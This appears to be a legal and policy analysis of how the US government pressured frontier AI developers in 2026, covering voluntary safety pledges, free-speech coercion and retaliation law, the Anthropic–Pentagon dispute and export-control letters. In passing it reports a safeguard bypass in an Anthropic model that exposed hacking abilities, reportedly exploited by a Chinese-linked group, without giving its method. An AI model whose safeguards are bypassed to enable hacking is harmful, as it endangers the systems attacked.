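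The Accord mainly concerns how companies supervise themselves. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, drily summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the Accord as a path to self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

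The September text had no dates. On 3 December the White House's Super Intelligence Force met the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic), and the White House then published a timetable, which The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) sets out. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. Each company will also "aim" to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance (quoted in Reuters, *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord*, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

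The Accord is a much better instrument than a telephone call because everyone, including the companies, knows what the companies promised and by when. But the companies do not know what would follow a missed deadline. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering turning the Accord into binding regulation. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and a vice chair of the Force, attended the December meeting. In October, he had told The Information that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line, as reported in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026). The companies could remember that remark in December without his repeating it.

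### The case that this is licensing in practice

De facto licensing means that companies need official approval in practice though no law requires a licence. The Center for American Progress makes the fullest argument that frontier developers are now in that position. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that the steps together amount to one. The argument rests on four premises:

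1. Officials can impose a heavy cost on a developer at will.
2. Developers know this.
3. Officials tell a developer what they want.
4. The developer complies because of the cost it would otherwise face.

If all four hold, officials can control releases without ever issuing a licence.

The June order is the main evidence that the federal government can seriously harm a developer. Commerce acted about a day after the first warning, without an interagency review, and Anthropic's models stayed off the general market until the restrictions ended on 30 June. Kessler's statement that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" confirms that the agency believed it could impose such restrictions again. The government can also apply pressure through its purchasing, since Fenwick notes that it is a significant customer of many frontier developers.

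Section 3(c) is a weak defense of the administration because BIS did not rely on section 3 in June and would not need it next time. A better defense is that "at will" is an exaggeration, because lawyers dispute whether export-control law covers an online model at all, and a judge might have stopped the order. Still, the order lasted 18 days, and few lawsuits end that fast. A developer deciding whether to refuse a request has to consider the immediate loss, even if it expects to win in court later.

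After June, developers almost certainly know about this power, and Kessler told Congress that they do. His remark is weaker evidence of what would cause BIS to act. S&P Global's report of his exchange with Representative Bera says BIS has these tools if companies do not follow the pathway in the executive order, but that condition is the reporter's paraphrase, not a quotation. If Kessler stated it that way, he tied export restrictions to a failure to cooperate, however dangerous or safe the model. He may have meant only that BIS could still restrict a dangerous model whose developer had avoided testing. A developer's lawyer would have to plan for the harsher meaning. The remark came five days after GPT-5.6 went on general release, so it cannot explain why OpenAI held the model back in June, though the order against Anthropic could.

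OpenAI says that officials stated a wish in the case of GPT-5.6. The evidence is thinner elsewhere. Forlini reports that Google said on 21 July that it had given the government access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, but that does not establish that anyone asked for it. The framework counts as a stated wish only for the companies that have seen it. The wishes in the Accord are public, although the companies helped set the dates and may have softened them.

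The argument is weakest on motive. The Center for American Progress writes that OpenAI certainly "took note" of what had happened to Anthropic. No doubt it did, but it may have acted for any of several other reasons. A model that is good at hacking could do harm, and its developer would get the blame. Government testers may know about threats that a private company cannot see. A firm that sells to federal agencies wants to be on good terms with them even if nobody threatens it. A completed review may also impress customers, which is what the open-weight developers fear.

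Some developers want the government to have more power. According to Gao, Anthropic has called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation, and supports letting the government block the deployment of high-risk models. It also chose to limit access to its first Mythos model in April, two months before the export order, so a restricted launch doesn't by itself show that a developer acted out of fear. Altman's "bad news" shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but not why it gave way, since people also defer to requests they find inconvenient but reasonable.

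Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks motive matters less than a company's inability to refuse. She told Gao that the White House had built what amounts to a "soft compliance system", in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides that its model is a national security risk. Her claim is narrower than saying that the White House has created a full licensing system, because it applies only to models that officials consider dangerous. But it still depends on a prediction about how officials would treat the next developer that refused.

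### What uneventful releases can prove

A release without a public clash is evidence against the licensing argument only if the developer bypassed the government or ignored an objection, since most applicants under an ordinary licensing system get their licences too. Several models came out this way in the summer of 2026, but Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber is a poor counterexample because Google had given the government access first.

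Officials evidently did not hold back every new model from a leading developer. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5 around the end of June, while the public was still waiting for both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. *the once and future fable 5*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, described Sonnet 5 as a cheaper and faster version of the older Opus 4.8 and referred to "our new ad hoc licensing regime". If there was a licence requirement in practice, it applied near the top of the range, and developers had to guess which models it covered.

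Microsoft and Amazon are not among the Accord's six signatories, although Microsoft attended the August briefing. Their absence alone is weak evidence that the Accord is voluntary, because they may have stayed out for their own reasons, or the White House may not have pressed them to sign. If either company declined to sign and suffered nothing for it, that would be good evidence.

On this evidence, "de facto licensing" fairly describes what happened to GPT-5.6, provided that OpenAI expected trouble if it launched without consent. The term goes too far for American AI policy as a whole, because it does not fit open-weight models, which the framework leaves out, or the Accord, which does not make a release depend on government consent.

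### Telling consent from fear

A developer that agrees with the government usually behaves like one that fears it, and both submit their models. If every company complies, officials never have to punish anyone, so the absence of punishment is equally consistent with a friendly partnership and an effective threat. The two explanations do lead to different predictions in a few cases.

| Evidence | If companies consent | If companies are afraid | Record to early December 2026 |
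|---|---|---|---|
| A developer releases a model over an objection | Officials criticise it but take no action | An agency uses a power over the company | Anthropic kept its models online after a request on 12 June, and the export order followed the same day |
| A company's internal papers from before the decision | They discuss security, testing and customers | They discuss export controls and lost contracts | OpenAI has published none for GPT-5.6 |
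| Behaviour before and after 12 June | Much the same | Developers start to concede what they used to refuse | Government testing began before June; OpenAI delayed a general launch at officials' request two weeks after |
| Officials promise not to use export controls against companies that stay out | Cooperation continues | Cooperation falls | Kessler and Michael have both pointed to export controls instead |

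Comparing company behaviour before and after June is the most informative test available without access to company files. Anthropic let government testers try Fable 5 before the export order, so testing alone can be explained without a threat. Giving up a planned public launch is a larger concession, and the only clear example came soon after the threat. This favours fear as the explanation, but one example is weak evidence. OpenAI's model may also have been more capable than any it had released before, which would have given a cautious company its own reason to wait.

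Internal papers would be stronger evidence, especially if OpenAI's lawyers or directors wrote down what they expected to happen if the company refused, though even those could show mixed motives. The test is whether the company would have made the same decision had it been certain that no penalty would follow. A binding promise from officials not to penalize refusal would therefore reveal more than any number of statements from companies that they are happy to help. Companies that depend on the government's goodwill have reason to call their cooperation voluntary whether or not it is.

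The promise would have to be specific to be of much use. BIS could state publicly that it will not treat a developer's absence from the framework as a ground for an is-informed letter, and that it will act only on stated evidence about the model itself. That would remove the threat implied by Kessler's remark and still let the government deal with a dangerous release.

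## When pressure becomes coercion or retaliation

When a company sues over government pressure under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, courts mainly ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood what officials said, and the company does not have to prove that it was actually afraid. Officials may argue for their own views in public and in private. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) describes the courts' task as separating attempts to "convince" private parties from attempts to "coerce" them in order to punish or suppress disfavoured speech. Courts have developed this distinction largely in disputes over books, classified advertisements and gun insurance.

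### Bantam Books, Backpage and Vullo

In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission set up to protect young people's morals. The commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation, and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done. The commission had no power to ban books or fine anyone, so in theory the distributor could have ignored the letters, but he stopped selling the books. Four publishers sued. The Court found a system of informal censorship that worked through the "threat of invoking legal sanctions and other means of coercion" (quoted in Midpage's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*).

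The Court did allow officials to consult privately with a distributor if they genuinely mean to help it comply with the law and avoid prosecution. An export-control official who calls a developer to explain an existing licence requirement could rely on that passage.

In Backpage v. Dart (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago held that an official's threat can violate the First Amendment even if he could not have carried it out himself. Sheriff Thomas Dart, who wanted to shut down a website's adult advertisements, wrote on official letterhead to Visa and Mastercard, told them to stop processing payments for the site, and mentioned a money-laundering statute. Both companies did so within days, although Dart had no authority over them. A Visa executive swore that the company had not felt threatened, but Judge Richard Posner gave this little weight, reasoning in effect that an executive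 would be unlikely to say anything else. A developer's public statement that it was happy to cooperate would therefore not settle in court whether it had been coerced.

The current test comes from National Rifle Association v. Vullo (2024). Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, was investigating insurance sold through the NRA. After the school shooting in Parkland, Florida, she allegedly told the insurer Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. She also sent insurers and banks guidance letters urging them to consider the "reputational risks" of such ties. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the alleged conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that an official "cannot do indirectly what she is barred from doing directly" (quoted in FIRE's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*).

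A plaintiff has to show conduct that, in context, a person could reasonably understand as a threat of adverse government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been using four factors to decide this, and the Supreme Court found them helpful:

1. the official's choice of words and tone;
2. whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient;
3. whether the recipient perceived a threat;
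4. whether the official referred to adverse consequences.

No factor is decisive, and the official does not have to make the threat explicit. The more direct the official's authority, the less free a recipient will feel to refuse. The Court also rejected the defence that some of the insurance was illegal. Officials may enforce the law against a violator but may not offer leniency in exchange for silencing someone else.

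The NRA established the principle but later lost its claims against Vullo. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *NRA v. Vullo* (2025), the Supreme Court had left open whether she had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke a clearly established rule. On 17 July 2025, the Second Circuit held that she had immunity. It reasoned that when she acted, no precedent had clearly extended the principle to pressure over "nonexpressive" business such as underwriting, according to Insurance Business' *NRA loses First Amendment appeal as court shields NY regulator*. The judges stressed the "markedly attenuated link" between valid law enforcement against a business partner and harm to the NRA's speech, as quoted in Mealey's' *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). On 23 February 2026, the Supreme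 Court declined to hear the case again, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*.

Qualified immunity makes damages an unreliable remedy for a company whose launch date has already passed, but a court can still order officials to stop. Officials who act after 2024 will find it harder to claim they didn't know the rule in Vullo, though they can still argue that no court has applied it to AI models.

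### Five degrees of pressure on a developer

If we assume for now that releasing a model is a form of speech, the factors sort most conversations between officials and developers fairly well, but one case is difficult.

| What an official does | Authority over the developer | Mention of a penalty | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls a launch reckless in a newspaper interview | Depends on the office | None | Persuasion |
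| Asks for a two-week delay | Depends on the office | None | Persuasion, unless the setting supplies a threat |
| Asks for the delay and brings up export controls | Direct, if the official is from the Commerce Department | Implied or open | Probably coercion, unless the official is explaining a real legal duty |
| Asks for the delay soon after the government penalised a rival that refused | Direct, and recently used | None aloud | Arguable |
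| Orders the developer to withdraw the model | Asserted in the order | Open | Coercion; the dispute moves to whether the order is lawful |

A cabinet secretary can call an AI developer's product dangerous without violating the First Amendment, even if the developer loses customers as a result. That could change if the secretary were deciding the developer's licence application at the time and mentioned the application when criticising the product.

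When a request is plain, the office it comes from matters more than its wording. A developer can refuse the Commerce Department's model testers with little to fear from them directly. The same request from the Commerce Secretary has more force. Under Backpage, officials cannot rely entirely on this distinction, because a White House adviser with no regulatory post may be able to get another office to act, much as the sheriff in that case appeared able to bring in prosecutors.

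When an official brings up export controls, a judge would want to know why. If she points to a published regulation and explains that the planned release needs a licence, she is helping the company avoid a violation, which Bantam Books allows. If she remarks that the department would rather not have to send an is-informed letter, she is offering to spare the company a penalty in return for a concession, much as Vullo allegedly did with Lloyd's. The duty imposed by such a letter may not exist until the company has declined, so she can hardly claim to be explaining it.

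OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6, which followed the order against Anthropic by two weeks, belongs near the fourth row, where the law is least clear. Nobody has reported a threat, but a judge could reasonably conclude from the timing that OpenAI understood it might be penalized for refusing. But if every request made after a penalty counted as a threat, the government could not penalize one AI company and still make voluntary requests of others. Courts would have to look for a closer connection between the penalty and the request, such as officials telling the second company why they had punished the first. On the public evidence, OpenAI could probably have got past an early motion to dismiss, where a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, but it would have struggled to win at trial without testimony or documents about the calls.

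The 12 June telephone call to Anthropic was already close to an order if officials did set a 90-minute deadline, because a deadline implies a consequence for missing it. After the Commerce Department's letter arrived, Anthropic no longer needed a test for veiled threats.

### Whether a model is speech

These protections cover speech. The distributor in Rhode Island sold books, and Backpage published advertisements. According to Hudson's summary in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson emphasised in her concurrence that a plaintiff must show a First Amendment violation as well as coercion. If a frontier model is simply a dangerous machine, an official who coerces its developer into a delay may be breaking some other law, but is not violating the First Amendment. The First Amendment may apply differently to a model's weights, its outputs and the developer's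 decision to release it.

The best argument for protecting the publication of weights comes from two older disputes over export controls. In Bernstein v. Department of Justice, a mathematician wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, and the government required a licence. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco held in 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement of official permission before publication. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed the rules, and the case set no final precedent. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

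However, nobody can read the billions of numbers in a frontier model's weights the way people can read source code. Researchers study the weights with other software, and most people who download them want to run the model. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a third appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. The government could defend a restriction on a model with strong hacking abilities in the same way. It would have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

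The code cases also best fit developers that publish open weights, which have the strongest claim to be publishing something, but the government's voluntary framework reportedly leaves those developers out. Anthropic has a weaker claim because it keeps its weights secret and sold access to Fable 5 as an online service.

For a service like that, the better argument concerns outputs. A chatbot produces essays, advice and jokes, which the First Amendment would protect if a person wrote them. The developer also shapes the outputs by deciding what the model will refuse to discuss and how it answers. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a social media company's choices about which posts to display as expression, and a developer could compare its training choices to those. Users have interests too, because the Constitution protects a right to receive information and many users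 write with the model's help.

The opposing argument is that no person chose the words. A developer sets general tendencies and usually doesn't know what the model will tell a given customer, so it is hard to identify a message the developer meant to convey. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a similar doubt in Moody about companies that leave editorial judgments to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, although she let the company assert its users' rights.

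Releasing a model is partly selling a product and partly making all this expression possible. A city can close a printing works over a faulty boiler without censoring anybody, even though this stops a great deal of printing, but it can't use the boiler as an excuse if it closed the works because of the pamphlets. Courts are likely to treat models similarly and ask what officials were trying to stop. In June officials said they were worried about hacking, which concerns what the model can do. A developer could still object that the order was excessive because it covered the whole service, including poetry and tax questions, when the concern was about cybersecurity. That argument is reasonable, but it is a weaker basis for a lawsuit than a record of officials objecting to the model's opinions.

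An ordinary security request to delay a model is hard to challenge under Bantam Books, even when officials back it with threats. A developer has a much stronger case if it can show that officials were reacting to something the company had said.

### What a company must prove to show retaliation

Retaliation is a penalty for protected speech. An AI company can base a retaliation claim on an essay, an interview or a lawsuit, so a judge does not need to decide whether a model is speech. The penalty can fall on ordinary business. For example, NRA-endorsed insurance was not speech, but an official could still target it to punish the group's advocacy.

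Courts state the elements of a retaliation claim in slightly different ways. Judge Gregory Katsas of the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia Circuit, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), required a company to prove that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took materially adverse action against it, and that the speech caused the action. In California, federal courts ask whether the action would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking, and whether the speech was a substantial motivating factor. If the company proves that much, the government must show that it would have taken the same action anyway, not just that it could have.

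Causation is usually the hardest element to prove. Officials rarely write down that they are punishing a critic, and a company that criticises the government is often also in a business dispute with it, as Anthropic was with the Pentagon in early 2026.

### The Pentagon dispute

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic held a top-secret facility clearance and, from July 2025, an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms for defence users were looser than its commercial ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing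 them and could not see how the military used the model.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law was not written with AI in mind. He made similar arguments publicly in a January essay and a February newspaper interview.

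Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

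Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump called the company "radical left" and "woke" on social media and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He announced the designation and declared that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

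The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on two statutes. Congress enacted section 3252 of title 10 after growing concerned in 2010 about attacks through foreign technology. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 procurement-security law, gives agencies a similar power. Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that these were separate designations under separate authority. Companies challenge an action under the 2018 law directly in that appeals court, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one there and one in California.

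### How two courts read the same week

Judge Rita Lin in California provisionally blocked the measures on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic without a trial on most of its claims, including retaliation, lack of fair procedure, and breach of section 3252. She rejected a claim that the president had violated the separation of powers.

On retaliation, Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. The Pentagon's only risk analysis was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had led the negotiations. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Officials attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in the two announcements of 27 February, which they published before completing the findings that the statute requires. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a contract, saying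 they were "very close". Lin thought it implausible that Michael believed he was negotiating with a saboteur.

The government replied that it had acted because of the contract dispute and would have done so even if Anthropic had kept silent. Lin found that the government had not proved this. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years without causing distrust, and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the disagreement became public. The government also argued in its filings that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin observed that, on that theory, accepting the Pentagon's terms would not have protected the company.

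Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, drew the opposite conclusion from much the same timeline on 25 September. He agreed that Anthropic's advocacy was protected and that the exclusion harmed the company, but saw "no causal connection between the two". Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. The Secretary acted only when the company finally refused the term. Katsas dismissed Hegseth's language as "pungent" rhetoric that seldom helps a court judge whether an action is lawful, and noted that the same post demanded access for every lawful purpose.

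Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Reason, she concluded that the statute did not authorise the action, so she did not reach the free-speech question. The vote on retaliation was therefore two to none.

The courts reached different conclusions partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing the president's instruction to every agency and Hegseth's ban on private dealings, along with the section 3252 designation. A disagreement over military contract terms does little to explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the Army could not buy it for its payroll department. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain. The contract disagreement better explains this narrower action, because a buyer commonly stops using a supplier that rejects its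 terms.

The statutes also differ in whose actions they cover. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic did not meet that definition. Section 4713 refers to "any person", so the government did not have to show that the company was an adversary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority held the department had "ample support" for finding a covered risk.

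The two courts also differed in how much they trusted the evidence. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*) against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict. Lin accepted that judges owe the government deference on national security, but she looked for evidence to support the memo. She found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change a model or shut it down once it was deployed.

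These differences explain much of the split but not all of it. The judges still disagreed about whether Anthropic's refusal of 26 February was a business decision or a public argument, though it was plainly both. Katsas treated the refusal as the cause and the publicity as incidental, while Lin thought the publicity had provoked the punishment. Lin's reading better explains why officials announced such sweeping measures on social media while still hoping for a deal, but Katsas's better explains why years of criticism had brought Anthropic no penalty. The contract dispute plausibly explains the exclusion, but not the ban on all private business.

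Outside commentators also disagreed. *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, supported Lin and criticised officials who make flimsy security allegations and attack companies online. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses, but agreed with Lin that invoking national security cannot end judicial review. After the appeals ruling, CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, called the decision troubling and warned of uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

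On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility and conflicts with Lin's ruling, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse counted three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. In California, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

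If both rulings survive, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems but cannot punish other companies for doing unrelated business with Anthropic. A developer that turns down a government contract term could still have its products kept out of the Pentagon's systems.

### Does the Pentagon dispute explain the June order?

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 about fifteen weeks after Hegseth's announcement, while both lawsuits were pending. The D.C. Circuit had heard argument on 19 May. Suing the government is protected activity, so Anthropic could cite the lawsuits as the speech that officials might have resented.

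There is also some overlap in the officials involved. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who took part in the calls of 12 June, had reposted the president's February message and announced that the Treasury was ending all use of Anthropic's products. Commerce Department offices also removed them. But both departments were following a presidential instruction, so their compliance is weak evidence of what Bessent or Lutnick thought of the company.

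In June, anonymous officials complained of recklessness and a lack of seriousness, much as Hegseth had earlier complained of arrogance. An official who penalises a company for how it argues comes close to penalising the argument. Under Lin's approach, such remarks could help prove motive. Katsas would probably give them little weight, particularly the June remarks, which unnamed officials made after the decision.

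Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The administration gave security reasons, mainly the bypass that Amazon found and the hacking abilities it exposed. Officials reportedly also suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was, but even if Anthropic is right, officials may have misjudged the danger rather than invented it.

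Relations had also improved since February. By Lin's account, Amodei had "productive and constructive" talks at the White House on 17 April, and the NSA and NASA reportedly began using Mythos around then. Lin cited this cooperation to show that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. The cooperation also weakens the idea that the June restrictions were retaliation, because an administration that wanted to punish Anthropic had little reason to spend the spring approving organisations that wanted its most powerful model. The government lifted the restrictions after 18 days, which fits a security measure better than retaliation, though it would also fit a brief show of power.

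The government would have a helpful precedent in American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump (2026). In that case, the federal appeals court that covers California found that stray hostile remarks were not enough to support a retaliation claim where an order had a legitimate basis in national security and the government would have issued it anyway. Lin distinguished that case because the hostile language was in the February measures against Anthropic themselves. Lutnick's letter of 12 June, as published, contained no hostile language.

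How the government treated similar companies could also reveal a motive. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same software flaws, yet the government issued no order against OpenAI. But officials feared the Mythos abilities that Fable 5's safeguards held back, and GPT-5.5 did not have those abilities. GPT-5.6 is a closer match, and the government issued no order against it either. That is consistent with a grudge against Anthropic, but a simpler explanation is that OpenAI complied with the officials' request and Anthropic did not.

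On the public record, the Pentagon dispute is a reason to examine the June order closely, but only weak evidence that officials issued it out of revenge. Messages from 11 and 12 June would be far more informative, especially any that mentioned the lawsuits or Amodei's politics. If they showed that officials were angry because Amodei would not take the model down, a retaliation claim would probably fail, since keeping a product on sale does not in itself express a protected opinion. Anthropic would then have to argue that Commerce lacked the legal power to issue the order.

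## Whether export-control law allowed the order

Officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, but no rule let them require it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead used his department's power to require export licences. Congress and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) designed that power mainly to keep weapons technology and sensitive goods from foreign adversaries. Lutnick's order was lawful only if both the models fell under one of the two provisions he cited and letting a foreigner use a model over the internet counts as an export.

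### How an is-informed letter works

Exporters ordinarily consult the Export Administration Regulations, the published rules that BIS administers, to learn whether they need a licence. An is-informed letter adds a licence requirement for one company only, even if the item is not on a control list. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs Commerce to maintain a process for informing people individually that they need a licence.

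BIS does not have to propose such a letter for public comment, because it has already published the regulation that creates the power and the letter only applies that regulation to one company. The 2018 Act also exempts export controls from the rulemaking requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the licence requirement therefore takes effect at once. The letters are also harder to challenge, because the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on judicial review.

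BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. In August 2022, BIS told Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell two of its most advanced AI chips there, and that October BIS published a general rule. Nvidia received another such letter in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). The chip letters typically covered physical products going to one country, sometimes to particular buyers whom BIS linked to weapons programmes, and BIS often published a general rule afterwards. The June letter covered every foreigner in the world, and Commerce withdrew it without publishing a general rule.

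Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* lists four kinds of transfer that the letter covered: taking a model out of the United States, moving it between foreign countries, transferring it within one foreign country, and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States. For any of these, Anthropic had to apply through a BIS website for what Lutnick called an "individually-validated license", as reprinted by News Times. The requirement was to last until BIS changed or cancelled it in another letter.

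Lutnick sent that further letter on 26 June. It exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June he withdrew the remaining controls, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

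### Interim controls on emerging technology

One of the two provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of the 2018 Act, concerns emerging and foundational technologies. It requires the Secretary to control exports of "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)", according to the text on FindLaw. The Secretary may impose "interim controls", for example by telling a company that it needs a licence. The provision therefore authorises is-informed letters, but only for technology the government has identified under subsection (a).

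Section 4817(a) sets out how the government must identify the technologies the section covers. The President leads a process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies look for technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". The agencies must consider how far other countries have developed a technology, how controls would affect its development at home, and whether controls would stop it from spreading abroad. The process must also "include a notice and comment period". To rely on section 4817, Commerce needed to show that the agencies had identified frontier models, or a category that includes them, through this process.

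No public evidence shows that they had. When Kessler testified that the order needed no interagency review, as S&P Global reported, he was describing BIS's general practice with is-informed letters. He may be right about letters under other provisions, but section 4817 has its own procedure. BIS had started to follow that procedure in 2018, when it gave the public 30 days to comment on how to identify emerging technologies, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*. The notice listed artificial intelligence among the fields under consideration but proposed no new controls, and asking for such comments is only an early step in identifying a technology.

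The text favours Anthropic on this point, because the sentence attaches interim controls to technology that the agencies have already identified. The government's best answer rests on the word "interim". An emergency control is of little use if officials must first spend months consulting, and Congress presumably mentioned letters because they are quick. But a letter would still be useful if identification had to come first, because it would control the technology while BIS drafted a permanent regulation. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether Commerce had followed the process and, if not, why it could skip it. *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, contains their questions but cites the wrong paragraph for the notice requirement.

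Section 4817 has two other relevant limits. In deciding how strict a control should be, the Secretary must consider which countries already face export restrictions and who is likely to use the technology. The June letter treated Canada and China alike. The section also bars the Secretary from using it to control anything covered by section 1702(b) of the same title, which protects trade in informational materials such as books and films. As Harvard Law Review notes, this protection limits sanctions, and the export regulations generally have no equivalent. But Lutnick became subject to it by relying on section 4817. Whether an AI model or its answers count as informational materials is an open question.

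### Military intelligence in named countries

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22(b) of the regulations, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows BIS to inform a company "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence for "specific exports". BIS may do this when it finds an "unacceptable risk" that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence end use or end user. The rule covers Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran and North Korea, and it applies to their military-intelligence organisations wherever they operate.

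The definitions are narrow. A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces, such as Russia's GRU. A military-intelligence end use means developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation. BIS created these controls through *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* in January 2021 to carry out Congress's instruction to control exports and services that help foreign military intelligence. The provision would not cover a criminal gang that used Fable 5 to rob banks, even if the gang worked from Moscow.

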